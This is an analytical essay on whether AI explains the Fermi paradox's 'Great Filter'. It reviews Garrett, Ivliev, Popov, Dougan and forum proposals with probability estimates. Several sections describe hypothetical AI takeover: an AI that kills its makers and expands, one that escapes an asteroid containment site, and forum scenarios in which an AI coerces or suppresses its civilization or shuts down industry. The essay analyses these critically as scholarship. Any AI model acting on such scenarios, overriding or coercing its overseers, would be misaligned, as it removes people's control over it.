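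Ivliev supports this with rough figures. A 10-kilogram probe at a hundredth of the speed of light carries 4.5 × 10¹³ joules of kinetic energy, about as much as sunlight delivers to a square kilometre near the Earth's orbit in nine hours. Roughly 10,000 target systems lie within 100 light years, so one launch a year would supply a probe for each in 10,000 years. If each successful probe built two or three more, there could be between a million and a billion sites within a few million years.

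He also states the case for launching them as an inequality:

$$pV > c$$

Here p is the chance, per billion years, that a catastrophe ends a civilization with no backup elsewhere, V is the value the civilization places on its survival and its knowledge, and c is the share of its energy budget that the programme would use. Because c is so small, even a modest p should be enough. The inequality is loose, since Ivliev doesn't explain how to express V in the same terms as c. But Ivliev reasonably argues that a backup requiring so little energy is worth having for anyone who expects to exist for a very long time.

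Ivliev mostly discusses civilizations that survive AI. His argument applies just as well to an AI that has killed its makers, because his threshold requires very little from living beings. An AI that values its own survival has the same reason to make backups as a civilization does. Garrett's filter would then work only if the AI failed before it reached Ivliev's threshold.

The reply has its own weakness. Ivliev infers from the lack of any known artefact that no old civilization near us passed the threshold. But he expects the machines to be small and quiet, and he says that searches for artefacts are underdeveloped. Until somebody has looked properly, the lack of known probes is weak evidence for his conclusion.

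In *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (2026), Darren Dougan proposes a different filter: intelligent species die out because they have too few children. He expects machines to take over more of the work as the population falls, so he asks why we don't see machines colonizing the Galaxy, a question Garrett leaves open. He answers that machines will never become conscious and will remain tools, which stop working when their owners are gone.

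Garrett can't use this answer, because he expects a superintelligence to manage without its makers. It isn't convincing in Dougan's case either. A machine doesn't need to be conscious to repair a power station or copy itself. In Dougan's main forecast, the human population doesn't fall below 10,000 until about the year 3000, which would leave centuries to automate everything. He also treats our failure to detect aliens as evidence that machines can't become conscious, which assumes that other civilizations existed and built them.

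In his two later papers on the silence, Garrett doesn't defend the claim that a superintelligence dies with its makers. In *Blink and you'll miss it*, he suggests nearly the reverse, that even if humans fail to control AI, a post-biological civilization might emerge that "continues to evolve and expand autonomously". He doesn't mention that in the conclusion of his 2024 paper, biological and post-biological civilizations perish together.

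Garrett's new explanation of the silence, which he calls a "transcendence filter", is that civilizations outgrow the technology we can detect. Unlike the 2024 paper, this explanation includes the surviving AI, but it still doesn't account for the missing large structures. Garrett expects these to last for millions of years, and he concedes that we might have expected to find long-lived relics of older technology by now. *SETI's blind spot* repeats the detection-window model and doesn't cite the 2024 paper.

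### How the press reported the 2024 paper

Most of the popular accounts below leave out the surviving AI, but none of them distorts Garrett's paper by turning the question in its title into a statement.

Garrett wrote the first article himself for The Conversation, and Space.com reprinted it. The others are Universe Today's *Does the Rise of AI Explain the Great Silence in the Universe?*, Advanced Science News' *Could AI be the reason we haven't encountered alien civilizations?* (2024), and the Centauri Dreams article with its 54 comments.

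| Account | Raises the objection | States the claim as fact |
|---|---|---|
| The Conversation | No | No: AI "could be such a filter" |
| The Conversation, reprinted by Space.com | No | No: AI "may be to blame" |
| Universe Today | No | No: "If Garrett is correct" |
| Advanced Science News | No | No: AI "might be the explanation" |
| Centauri Dreams, article | Yes, but leaves it unresolved | No: the headline is a question |
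| Centauri Dreams, comments | Yes, several readers | No: several reject the claim |

The only disaster Garrett describes in detail in his article in The Conversation is a war that destroys the AI systems too, so someone who read only that article would have little reason to ask what happened to the machines.

The other two accounts that omit the objection are harder to excuse. In Universe Today, Evan Gough explains that a superintelligence might no longer need the life that created it, and adds that AI is free of the biological limits that hold back our space travel. Together, these points suggest that the AI would leave, but he turns to how humans should respond. He even discusses Garrett's idea of keeping an experimental AI on an asteroid without the resources to escape, but treats its escape only as a danger to people.

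Advanced Science News calls the paper "sensational" and describes a hostile superintelligence as a worst case. Its article covers what happens to biological civilizations when AI systems no longer require them, but not what happens to the AI systems.

Paul Gilster, who writes Centauri Dreams, does see the problem. He notes that the limit of 100 to 200 years may apply to biological civilizations and asks about the machines that may replace them. He says their activities should show up in searches for technosignatures, but so far nothing has. He then quotes Garrett's passage on machines in space and turns to the risk of war without saying whether Garrett has an answer.

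His readers made the point more forcefully. One complained that Garrett expects AI to help with space exploration but apparently never to explore space itself. Another, who posts as Eniac, wrote that AI "does not solve the Fermi paradox, it strengthens it" and called the idea of a superintelligence exterminating itself along with humanity "rather absurd". When someone replied that the expanding machines might not have reached us yet, Eniac answered that they could cross the Galaxy in a few hundred thousand years and had already had billions of years to do it.

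Even a reader who agreed with Garrett about the danger asked why a victorious superintelligence wouldn't broadcast. The reader thought it might be interested in hearing from others like itself.

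## Proposals in which AI survives but stays quiet

The visibility objection assumes that an AI that outlives or governs its makers will take resources from other planets and stars. Several authors deny this and expect AI, or the machines it runs, to do nothing we could see from Earth, though they disagree about why.

### Popov's rational AI

The astrophysicist Sergey Popov published *AI rationality as an explanation of the Fermi paradox* in the Russian science newspaper *Troitsky Variant* in May 2026. According to Ivliev, Popov argues that an advanced civilization's decisions become too complex for its members, who hand more and more of them to AI, which makes the decisions more rational. If the main reasons for settling the Galaxy are prestige and romance, a rational planner will reject the project.

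Under this filter, the civilization survives. It could stay at home for a billion years with its AI still working, and astronomers on Earth would see no sign of expansion.

Rudolf Albrecht published a precursor to this idea in a 1988 book chapter, which Ivliev also summarizes. He argued that the conquest of space would not repeat the history of the conquistadors, because the technology it requires could change people's motives for going. He thought humans might end up as passengers in systems they had built.

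The history of spaceflight offers some support for Popov's view. The United States sent astronauts to the Moon largely for the prestige of beating the Soviet Union, and it stopped in 1972, after it had won. But space agencies kept sending uncrewed probes to the planets because scientists wanted to know what was there.

The argument is weakest where it moves from "rational" to "unwilling to expand". A rational agent chooses good means to its goals, but being rational doesn't determine what those goals are. If a civilization wants glory, a rational AI that serves it will look for the most efficient way to get glory, which might well be a fleet of starships. Popov's conclusion requires the AI to change what the civilization wants or overrule it, which could happen but needs a separate argument.

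### Ivliev's backups

Ivliev accepts that a rational AI might reject expansion for prestige, such as planting flags or sending heroic crewed missions, but he denies that it would reject all expansion. It could still have reasons to expand, including keeping a backup against disaster at home, studying living planets up close, preserving genomes and embryos, adding spare computing capacity, and keeping its options open. He concludes that a rational AI would have trouble explaining "why it would refuse to make interstellar backups".

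His argument applies to civilizations that have passed the threshold of self-extending industry in space, which he calls autonomous AI-cosmoindustry. It requires six capabilities:

- AI that can plan and manage operations for a long time without supervision
- Robots that can build, maintain and to some extent repair themselves
- The use of local ice, metals and rock
- Production of at least some critical components away from the home planet
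- Computers and archives that run for centuries on local energy
- Probes with a reasonable chance of reaching nearby stars

Humanity has early versions of a few of these. Space agencies have tested equipment for using local materials, and companies plan to put data centres in orbit. Ivliev mentions a satellite with about 120 kilowatts of computing power, which SpaceX unveiled in June 2026. It is the first model for a proposed constellation of up to a million. He treats such plans as commercial ambitions, not forecasts. No existing system can repair or copy itself in space without supplies from Earth. Ivliev puts the threshold roughly 50 to 200 years away and admits this is a guess.

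He expects a civilization that passes it to expand with small probes that stay dormant most of the time, settle in a few chosen systems and copy themselves only under strict control. The probes would leave weak local traces instead of megastructures.

Ivliev proposes that old civilizations that passed the threshold probably never arose close enough to reach us, and that their expansion would have been quiet if they had. Universe Today's account of the paper conflates the two claims when it says that the failure to find a galaxy-wide civilization "just means" that the successful ones are in a quiet state. But Ivliev thinks the absence of anyone who could have sent probes is a simpler explanation than hidden probes, because it doesn't require many independent civilizations to practise the same secrecy or restraint.

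If he is right that nobody is nearby, quietness is not needed to explain why we have detected no one. It is instead a prediction about what a search might find if he is wrong.

The prediction also conflicts with his reply to Popov. Ivliev argues that advanced civilizations will have different values, so even if most refuse to expand, a few will still do so. By the same reasoning, even if most of those few keep their machines small, some will not. He gives good reasons why an expanding AI might be discreet, such as concern for living planets and fear of uncontrolled replication, but he would need a reason that applied to nearly all expanding AIs.

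Another difficulty is controlling the probes. Ivliev says that the launching civilization could order any site to shut down, but an order sent to the other side of the Galaxy takes tens of thousands of years to arrive, and by then the site may have built others. His upper estimate is a billion sites, and if that number doubled seven more times, there would be more than one site for every star in the Galaxy.

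### What a small probe costs

Ivliev's figure for the energy of a 10-kilogram probe is correct. At 1 percent of the speed of light, the probe travels at 3 million metres per second, so its kinetic energy is

$$E_k = \tfrac{1}{2} m v^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 10 \times (3 \times 10^6)^2 = 4.5 \times 10^{13} \text{ joules}$$

A one-gigawatt power station produces about this much energy in half a day. Humanity uses energy at roughly 20 terawatts, so it consumes this much in a little over two seconds.

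But this is only the energy of the moving probe, and any real launch would use more. Suppose a laser pushes the probe by shining on a perfect mirror. Light carries very little momentum for its energy, and the energy the beam must deliver is

$$E_{\text{light}} = \tfrac{1}{2} m v c = 4.5 \times 10^{15} \text{ joules}$$

where c is the speed of light. That is a hundred times the kinetic energy, before counting the mass of the mirror or the light that misses it. It is still only about four minutes of humanity's energy use.

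The mass matters more, because ten kilograms is very little for a machine that has to stop at another star, find materials and start building. If the smallest workable seed weighed 100 tonnes, the same method would take 4.5 × 10¹⁹ joules, or nearly a month of humanity's energy use, so we could not launch many. A civilization with 10¹⁶ watts, Ivliev's lower figure for a planetary power, could launch one with 75 minutes of its supply.

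Energy is therefore unlikely to stop an advanced civilization. Building a probe that lasts the journey is a much more serious obstacle. At this speed, a probe takes over 400 years to reach the nearest star and 10,000 years to travel 100 light years, and it must still work when it arrives. Nobody has built a device that can do this, and the energy calculation doesn't show whether anybody could.

Ivliev's best argument against Popov is that if somebody could do this, the silence would be harder to explain because so few resources are needed. A project that takes a lot of resources needs the support of a whole civilization, which might refuse, but one that takes few only needs a small group to want it once.

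The machines would also be harder to find, because an expansion that uses little energy gives off little heat. The infrared limits of Huang and colleagues, for example, typically allow waste heat of at least 1.7 percent of the starlight of a galaxy like ours. Such a galaxy shines about as brightly as 30 billion Suns, so a billion sites could each give off half the Sun's output as heat and still stay below the limit in total. Ivliev's probes would use far less power than that.

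The fewer resources it takes to send probes, the more surprising it would be if nobody had sent any, and the less confident we can be that nobody did. How much we can infer from not having found any depends on how well anyone has searched.

### Dougan's idle machines

In Dougan's account, which doesn't require the AI to decide anything, a species dies out because it has too few children, and its machines stop because nobody is left to use them.

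His evidence comes from human birth rates. Worldwide, the average number of children per woman fell from 5.3 in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023, and a population needs about 2.1 to replace itself. Dougan fits a curve to this decline and extends it to a permanent level of about 1.35 in the 2200s. Each generation would then be

$$\frac{1.35}{2.1} \approx 0.64$$

times the size of the one before. At that rate the population falls by a factor of ten about every 150 years. If the figure settled at 0.6 instead, there would be fewer than 10,000 people left by the 2430s.

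Dougan thinks other technical species would follow the same course. They would have no predators, so evolution would already have given them small families. Medicine would keep their young alive, contraception would let them choose how many to have, and a comfortable life would offer them other things to do. Dougan thinks AI makes it less likely that the population would recover, because machines would keep life comfortable as the number of workers falls. Without them, a shrinking society might become poorer and then have more children again.

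The forecast is fragile because it extends about sixty years of data over many centuries and treats the species as a single population with a single birth rate. Suppose that 1 percent of people belong to communities that average three children per woman, that their descendants do the same, and that everyone else averages 1.35. The size of these communities relative to everyone else would grow by a factor of 2.2 each generation, and they would be the majority after six generations. This is the selection effect that Hanson described, in which whatever reproduces most comes to dominate. Dougan uses evolution to explain why families are small at the start, but he doesn't consider how it would change a population in which some people still want large ones.

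When he infers from the silence that machines never become conscious, he assumes that colonization requires consciousness, but it doesn't seem to. Plants spread across the continents, and hardly anybody thinks they are conscious. To spread, something has to reproduce and find materials and energy in new places. A machine that chose its actions by calculation could do this without being conscious. Consciousness wouldn't be enough either, since a conscious machine might be content to stay where it was.

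Dougan would do better to argue that machines lack goals of their own. If every task comes from a living owner, the machines run out of tasks and stop once their owners are gone. But an owner can set a task that has no end. A species in slow decline would have centuries to decide what to leave behind, and a stronger motive than anyone to launch Ivliev's archives. One lasting instruction to copy the archive and pass it on would be enough to start an expansion that continued after everyone who could stop it had died.

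### Two forum arguments

Two further proposals come from internet forums and have not been peer reviewed. They deserve attention more for the mechanisms they propose than for their evidence.

*The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination* argues that AI keeps its civilization small by force. According to the post, we see no other civilizations either because humanity is the first or because something prevents civilizations like ours from growing large enough to notice. It treats the first explanation as possible but too weakly supported to be the default. It then argues that large-scale industry in space would need enormous computing power, and that anyone with that much would build artificial general intelligence first because it would bring benefits sooner. The post concludes that the AI must impose the limit on growth because humans would never accept it for long.

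The AI could do this by killing them, persuading them or coercing them. According to the post, persuasion probably wouldn't last, because everybody would have to stay persuaded, and killing them would work only if the AI then also chose to limit itself. The post suggests that coercion is the most general route, since any AI that came to regard open-ended growth as dangerous or immoral would have a reason to suppress it. It calls the result a "large-footprint filter", which could come about through extinction but doesn't have to.

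A commenter objected that we see no traces of large AI civilizations either, so it makes no difference whether AIs dominate living beings. The reply was that if AIs don't dominate, then to explain the silence we have to explain both why the living beings don't expand and why their AIs don't. If a single AI were in charge, one explanation would be enough, and that AI could keep to a policy for far longer than billions of people with different opinions could.

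That is a fair point about how a policy might last on one planet, but it doesn't show that the policy would be to stay small. The post describes what would follow if AI came to oppose expansion, but its only real evidence that AI would do so is that we see no signs of other civilizations. This evidence is weak if civilizations are rare, as Sandberg and colleagues think they may well be, and the post dismisses that possibility too quickly.

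In another idea that circulated on forums in 2026, the AI has an ecological goal. Somebody, perhaps out of despair about the climate, tells a capable system to protect nature whatever the consequences, and the system shuts down industrial civilization. It then stays on its home planet because it regards expansion into space as further harm to nature. Its makers may survive as farmers. On this view, no civilization can escape by leaving its planet first, because it can't build self-replicating probes without advanced AI, and by then the dangerous systems will already exist.

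The last step doesn't follow. Every civilization may have to live with capable AI before it can send out probes, but that doesn't mean AI ruins them all in the meantime.

An AI with the goal of protecting a biosphere for as long as possible wouldn't necessarily stay at home. It would have to deflect asteroids and, in about a billion years, deal with a Sun that had grown too bright for life on Earth. It would also have reason to worry about industrial civilizations elsewhere. It would need machinery in space for all of this, and it could mine lifeless asteroids without harming any ecosystem. The AI would stay quiet only if its makers had happened to give it a goal that ruled out industry everywhere.

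### Which of these make AI the filter

AI is the Great Filter if it is the reason nearly all civilizations fail to expand visibly. An AI that governs a happy civilization and forbids it to leave home therefore counts as much as one that releases a virus.

| Proposal | What prevents a visible expansion | Is AI the filter? |
|---|---|---|
| Popov | AI rejects costly projects that serve prestige | Yes |
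| Ivliev | Almost nobody achieves self-sustaining industry in space | Only if AI is what stops them |
| Dougan | Birth rates fall and machines stop working | No |
| *The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination* | AI suppresses growth by force | Yes |
| AI with an ecological goal | AI shuts down industry | Yes |

Ivliev names several things that might keep civilizations from reaching his threshold, including failure to align AI, poor governance of technology, and the difficulty of building machines and sustaining industry away from the home planet. He also says his proposal is compatible with life or intelligence being rare. If the origin of life is the main obstacle, his threshold is one more stage that almost nobody reaches. He contrasts his proposal with Garrett's by placing the decisive step later, at industry in space, which makes AI one possible cause of failure among several.

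In Dougan's proposal, a species dies out because its birth rate falls. AI makes the decline more comfortable and then fails to carry on afterwards. It is at most a contributing cause, since a species that never invented AI would still die out if he is right about contraception and wealth.

Popov's proposal and the two from the forums do make AI the filter. They avoid the visibility objection because, in each, the surviving AI has a reason not to expand. But they work only if that reason holds for practically every AI that any civilization builds.

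### Telling a quiet AI from no AI

An old probe in the Solar System would be the clearest evidence for or against any of these proposals. Ivliev recommends looking on the Moon, on asteroids, in stable orbits and in the Trojan regions, where the combined gravity of a planet and the Sun can hold small bodies in place for a very long time. Finding one would count heavily against Popov and the forum arguments, because it would show that at least one civilization had sent its machines out. It would support Ivliev's idea that the machines are small and durable, but contradict his claim that no nearby civilization ever built them.

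Finding nothing would tell us less. Let p be the probability that a quiet probe is present before anyone searches, and d the probability that the search would find it if it were there. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that a probe is present is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

If the initial probability is one half, the result depends on the quality of the search as follows.

| Chance that the search would find a probe | Probability that one is present after the search finds nothing |
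|---|---|
| 1% | 49.7% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

Today's searches belong near the top of the table. Even the sharpest camera in orbit around the Moon, on India's Chandrayaan-2 spacecraft, has a resolution of about a quarter of a metre per pixel, so a 10-kilogram probe might fill a pixel or two and look like a rock. Over hundreds of millions of years, dust from impacts could bury it. Most asteroids have been seen only as points of light. Ivliev accepts that failing to find artefacts would properly test his proposal only after a careful survey of the places where they could last.

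Even a perfect search of the Solar System couldn't detect an AI that never left home, so astronomers would have to examine other planets. Ivliev suggests looking for light on a planet's night side, odd features in its spectrum, and patterns of dust that nature is unlikely to produce. A single planet with active industry wouldn't show who ran it. But if astronomers found industry on a hundred planets, with signs that it had lasted for a million years and no trace of it around any neighbouring star, something would have to be keeping technical civilizations at home without destroying them. A quiet AI would be a reasonable explanation, but so would the difficulty of interstellar travel. Astronomers would probably need to intercept messages or examine the machines to decide between them.

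If the planets showed only industrial gases that were slowly disappearing, with no sign that anyone was still producing them, that would suggest that their civilizations had ended. This would fit the war in Garrett's proposal or the empty cities in Dougan's better than an AI that stays and governs.

The scenario in which the AI has an ecological goal is the hardest to test. If the AI succeeded, it would shut down the factories and might also remove their pollution from the air. From a distance, its planet would look like one that had life but had never had technology.

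## How uniform a silent AI filter would have to be

The proposals that AI is the Great Filter all work only if AI leads to silence in practically every civilization. The number of exceptions possible depends on how many civilizations there have been, which can be estimated from Garrett's figures.

### One exception in 144 million

Garrett estimates that N ≈ 0.01 L, which means that a new technical civilization appears about once a century. If that rate has held for ten billion years, the Galaxy has produced about 10⁸ of them. Let q, as in Verendel and Häggström's formula, be the chance that a civilization goes on to become visible, either by expanding itself or because an AI that replaced it expands. If the outcomes are independent of one another, the chance that none of n civilizations becomes visible is

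$$(1-q)^n \approx e^{-nq}$$

For an even chance of silence with n = 10⁸, we need

$$q = \frac{\ln 2}{10^8} \approx 7 \times 10^{-9}$$

That is about one in 144 million. If q is any higher, we should expect to see somebody.

Garrett writes that "almost all technical civilisations collapse" on timescales set by their adoption of AI. If "almost all" means 99.99 percent, then 10,000 out of 100 million civilizations escape, and the filter fails to explain the silence if even one of them expands. Hanson imagined a catastrophe that only one world in a million survives, which would still leave 100 survivors.

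The figure of 10⁸ is rough. Life on Earth took about four billion years to produce a technical species, so the Galaxy may have had few civilizations early in its history. Even if the true number is ten times smaller, q can be at most 7 × 10⁻⁸.

The requirement is even stricter for an AI that survives, because it has to stay quiet permanently. Bostrom points out in *Where Are They?* that a civilization which prefers to stay at home might change its mind after a hundred years or fifty thousand, and that either delay is too short to matter. If 10⁸ quiet AIs have appeared at a steady rate over ten billion years, their average age is five billion years and their combined age is 5 × 10¹⁷ years. For an even chance that none of them has ever started to expand, each AI's chance of starting in any given year can be at most 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁸. At that rate, an AI would stay quiet on average for about 50 million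 times the present age of the universe. This requirement applies both to Popov's rational planner and to an AI that restrains its makers by force. It doesn't apply to Garrett's nuclear war, because a civilization destroyed by war can't expand later.

### Quiet and loud civilizations

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, find a still stricter requirement by another route. They call a civilization loud if it expands fast, lasts long and visibly changes the space it occupies, and quiet if it fails on any of these counts. Their model of loud civilizations has three parameters:

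- how steeply the chance of advanced life rises with time, which they estimate from the number of improbable steps in the Earth's history
- how often loud civilizations appear, which they estimate by treating humanity's date as a typical one for a loud civilization to begin
- how fast loud civilizations expand, which they estimate from the fact that we don't see any

They then suppose that every loud civilization starts as a quiet one, and ask how many quiet ones there must be for each that turns loud. With their middle estimate for the first parameter, this ratio must exceed 10,000 before we should expect one other quiet civilization ever to have existed in our Galaxy. To expect one active now, the ratio must exceed ten million, assuming a quiet civilization lasts a million years. The ratio rises in proportion to the number of quiet civilizations, so Garrett's 10⁸ civilizations would require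 a ratio of about 10¹². These figures assume expansion at the speed of light. At half that speed, the ratio for past civilizations in the Galaxy is eight times lower.

This is thousands of times stricter than one in 144 million because loud civilizations can also arrive from other galaxies. In the model, each one eventually controls at least 100,000 galaxies, so loud civilizations have to be absent from a much larger region than the Milky Way. The infrared survey by Huang's group also supports a strict requirement, without relying on the model. If each nearby galaxy had also produced 10⁸ civilizations, the survey's limit of 0.016 percent of galaxies would mean that fewer than two civilizations in a trillion had taken up galaxy-scale engineering.

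Few people expect anything like this of our own species. One of the paper's four authors ran a Twitter poll in which the median answer for humanity was a ratio of about 2.5, or a 40 percent chance of becoming loud. Hanson and colleagues conclude that anyone who finds a ratio above 1,000 implausible should accept that there have probably never been aliens in our Galaxy. However, they also note that the self-indication assumption favours larger ratios, because these allow more civilizations like ours. This assumption makes a very reliable filter more plausible, but it doesn't provide a mechanism for one.

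One objection to all such calculations is that an expander that filled the Galaxy would have left no room for us. We could only ever have found the Galaxy empty, so its emptiness might seem to be no evidence about q. Hanson and colleagues combine this selection effect with very fast expansion to explain why we see no loud civilizations.

The effect doesn't make Garrett's numbers work, though. Even if q were only one in 10,000, an expander would probably have appeared within about a million years of the first civilization and filled the Galaxy billions of years before humans existed.

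### What is left for AI to explain if civilizations are rare

The requirement loosens quickly if there have been fewer civilizations. The table below keeps Garrett's astronomical factor of 0.1 and lowers his other factor, for life, intelligence and technology. The third column gives the highest q that still leaves an even chance of silence. The last column gives the chance of silence if there is no late filter and every civilization expands.

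| Factor for life, intelligence and technology | Expected civilizations in ten billion years | Highest q for an even chance of silence | Chance of silence if all expand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100,000,000 | 0.0000007% | Practically 0 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 | 0.007% | Practically 0 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 100 | 0.7% | Practically 0 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 10 | 7% | 0.005% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 69% | 37% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.1 | No limit | 90% |

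In the last row, the chance of a silent sky is already 90 percent without an AI filter, so even a perfectly reliable one could raise it by only 10 percentage points.

The claim is most plausible in the middle of the table. With ten earlier civilizations, a filter that stops 93 percent of them gives an even chance of silence, and it isn't absurd to think AI might be that dangerous. *The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination* similarly grants that humanity may be early, in which case a weaker force would be enough to keep the sky empty, but it gives this combination only a modest probability.

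But Garrett would have to give up most of his argument to assume that civilizations are this rare. If only ten have appeared in the Galaxy in ten billion years, N would be only 0.1 even if each transmitted for 100 million years. The Galaxy would then usually have no radio transmitters, and a lifetime of 100 to 200 years would not be needed to explain the silence. Rarity would also account for most of the filtering, because the factor for life, intelligence and technology would have fallen by seven powers of ten, while an AI filter that stops 93 percent of civilizations contributes little more than one power of ten.

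### The exchange on X

In June 2026 the economist Ben Golub began an exchange on X about AI and the Great Filter, and Hanson and Anders Sandberg replied. Sandberg, who wrote *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* with Drexler and Ord, linked to *When two existential risks are better than one* (Miller, 2018). In that paper, the economist James Miller treats unfriendly AI and the Great Filter as anti-correlated dangers, so that the more reason we have to fear one, the less we have to fear the other. This applies to an AI that expands after killing its makers, but not to one that kills them and then goes silent, because that AI would be both an unfriendly AI and the Great Filter.

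The researcher Gavin Leech described three scenarios that could allow for a silent AI of this kind. He gave them probabilities of 20, 5 and 2 percent, but admitted that he had made the numbers up. Their total of 27 percent makes a silent ending look like a serious possibility.

A rejoinder pointed out that every civilization would have to end silently, not just one. If each has a 27 percent chance of ending silently, the chance that all of them do is 0.27 raised to the power of the number of civilizations. For ten civilizations, that is about 2 in a million. For Garrett's 10⁸, it is a decimal with some 57 million zeros before the first nonzero digit.

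The rejoinder is right if 27 percent is the chance for each civilization separately. But a figure like Leech's could also be the probability that AI always ends in silence, for some reason that applies everywhere. In that case the number of civilizations makes no difference. Someone who thinks there is a 27 percent chance that interstellar travel is physically impossible doesn't multiply 0.27 by itself for every species that might attempt it.

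### Jensen's inequality

The rejoinder also used Jensen's inequality, a theorem that compares the results of averaging before and after applying a curved function. The theorem can support or undermine the rejoinder's argument, depending on what varies.

Suppose first that civilizations really differ. Half of them have a 4 percent chance of a silent ending and half have a 50 percent chance, so the average is still 27 percent. With s_i as the chance for civilization i and s̄ as the average, Jensen's inequality for the logarithm gives

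$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} s_i \le \bar{s}^{\,n}$$

For ten civilizations, the product is 0.04⁵ × 0.5⁵, or about 3 in a billion. That is several hundred times smaller than 0.27¹⁰, so fixed differences between civilizations strengthen the rejoinder.

Now suppose that all civilizations have the same chance s, but we don't know whether it is 4 percent or 50 percent and think the two equally likely. Our estimate for any single civilization is again 27 percent. This time the inequality points the other way:

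$$E[s^n] \ge (E[s])^n$$

where E means the average over our uncertainty. For ten civilizations, the chance that all are silent is half of 0.04¹⁰ plus half of 0.5¹⁰, or about 5 in 10,000. The same two numbers now make universal silence more than 200 times as likely as the rejoinder's calculation allows.

| What the 27 percent means | Chance that 10 are all silent | Chance that 10⁸ are all silent |
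|---|---|---|
| Each civilization has its own 27% chance | 2 in a million | Practically 0 |
| Half have a 4% chance and half have 50% | 3 in a billion | Practically 0 |
| All have the same chance, which is either 4% or 50% | 5 in 10,000 | Practically 0 |
| Either all are silent (27%) or none is (73%) | 27% | 27% |

The last row is the extreme case, in which one common cause determines the outcome for every civilization. It is the only row where silence has a reasonable chance with 10⁸ civilizations. We therefore have to assign some probability to a cause that makes silence almost certain, because shared uncertainty is not enough by itself, as the third row shows.

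The cause must also work almost without exception. Suppose there is a 27 percent chance that a common cause silences each AI with 99.99 percent reliability. About 10,000 AIs would still escape it, and the chance of a silent sky would again be practically zero. If the cause failed only once in 100 million cases, the chance of a silent sky would be 27 percent times e⁻¹, or about 10 percent.

Even if a common cause would silence every civilization, an empty sky could also be explained by civilizations being rare. Someone might give rarity a 50 percent chance, and the common cause a 27 percent chance if civilizations are common. For that person, an empty sky raises the probability of the common cause only from 13.5 to 21 percent.

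### Which proposals name a common cause

In *Where Are They?*, Bostrom similarly requires any late filter to stop virtually all civilizations. He considers asteroids and volcanoes poor candidates because some civilizations would be lucky and escape. He thinks the likeliest late filter is a technology that virtually all advanced civilizations discover and that almost always leads to disaster. AI is plausibly such a discovery, but to act as the filter, the disaster must also prevent the AI from expanding.

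Garrett identifies a pattern that civilizations might share, in which AI develops before space settlement. But this determines only when the danger arrives, not what the machines do afterwards. The nuclear war he describes would silence the machines, but it requires rival groups with large arsenals. A species that united under one government before it built computers would have no such rivals.

One comment on *The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination* suggests that advanced AIs face existential risks of their own, from conflicts among themselves or from dangerous technology. Conflict depends on circumstances, so some AIs should avoid it. Dangerous technology is a better candidate for a uniform filter, because a physics experiment that destroyed everything for light years around would do so whatever the AI's goals. It could be a common cause if every superintelligence were bound to try it, and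 did so before sending copies of itself far enough away. Nobody has identified such an experiment.

The post calls for a "universal forcing function" and proposes an AI that dominates its civilization. But domination doesn't explain why 10⁸ such AIs, built by different species for different purposes, would all choose to stay small. The AI with an ecological goal has the same problem.

Popov's proposal looks more promising, because rationality is supposed to be the same everywhere. But Ivliev argues that AI may increase the differences in what civilizations value. Rationality could be a common cause of silence only if it also led every AI to the same goals, or to different goals that all gave it reasons to stay at home.

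Physics might give AIs with very different goals a common reason to stay silent. Ivliev reviews two older ideas of this kind, neither of which requires AI to kill anyone. The transcension hypothesis holds that advanced civilizations turn inward, towards ever denser and more efficient computation. The aestivation hypothesis holds that they wait for the far future, when a colder universe will make computation more efficient. Because the laws of physics are the same for everyone, these ideas are better candidates for a common cause than an appeal to rationality. However, Ivliev points out that such an AI would have to prefer more computing at home to even the smallest backup programme. Critics have also challenged the aestivation hypothesis on thermodynamic grounds and because of what a civilization gives up while it waits.

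Bailey suggests that the first AI to arise moves through the Galaxy and destroys everyone else, so the common cause is a single agent. This requires only one AI with suitable goals instead of 10⁸, so the scenario is not made improbable by multiplying independent chances. It is the best answer to the rejoinder on X. The AI Bailey describes would be too conspicuous, because it seeks resources. An AI that destroyed others out of fear of rivals could meet the requirement in principle, if there were some reason why it had left the Earth alone.

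## What the proposals conclude for AI on Earth

Garrett and Bailey both end with advice for governments. Garrett wants strict global regulation of AI and faster progress towards living on other planets, and Bailey wants a worldwide moratorium on some AI research. Other writers have started from the same lack of evidence for alien civilizations and concluded that AI is less of a threat than it seems.

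### Regulation and a moratorium

Garrett doubts that his own advice on regulation will work. Countries have different economic and cultural priorities, some would bend the rules to get ahead of their rivals, and new systems would appear faster than anyone could write laws for them. Researchers in almost every field now work on AI, which would make rules hard to enforce. He concludes that regulation will be "very difficult, if not impossible to achieve", but also writes that the survival of consciousness in the universe may depend on it.

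Bailey wants the United States to lead the moratorium, with its intelligence agencies working with allies to analyse the risks. He doesn't specify which research should stop. Much of his closing argument is about psychology. He argues that when people hear of human extinction, they respond to the description rather than the event, which would include the deaths of their own families. A child's terminal illness frightens them more because they know such things happen, whereas they know AI disasters only from films. He hopes that thinking about the Great Filter will help officials take the danger seriously while they can still act.

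The Great Filter argument adds little to the reasons for regulating AI on Earth. Garrett bases his estimate that technological civilizations last 100 to 200 years on his account of AI on Earth, so when he cites that estimate as a reason to regulate AI here, he is using the same evidence twice.

Taken literally, the AI filter claim even counts against the advice to regulate AI. Carl Shulman argued in *Future Filter Fatalism* that, in general, if nearly every civilization fails to get past a filter, any plan that many of them would have tried probably doesn't work. At Garrett's rate, the Galaxy may have produced 100 million technical civilizations. If one in a hundred saw the danger and regulated AI, a million tried it and practically all failed. To have a good chance, we would need a plan that hardly any other civilization thought of, and regulation is one of the first ideas anyone has.

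Garrett could reply that few civilizations regulate AI in time, since he expects nearly all of them to misjudge it badly. But people on Earth were warning about intelligent machines decades before anyone could build a capable one, so such foresight doesn't seem rare. His advice makes more sense if AI is dangerous but isn't the filter, because regulation might then have a fair chance of working.

### Other planets as refuges

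Garrett argues that a civilization with several planets spreads its risk, because if AI destroys one settlement, the others survive and learn from the failure. Remote outposts could also serve as test sites, each for a different stage of AI development under controlled conditions, so that a failed experiment would not kill everyone.

Such a refuge would help against a nuclear war confined to Earth, provided the settlers could live without supplies from Earth. But Garrett expects superintelligence well before any self-sustaining settlement, so the refuge would be ready in time only if regulation slowed AI down, which he considers close to impossible.

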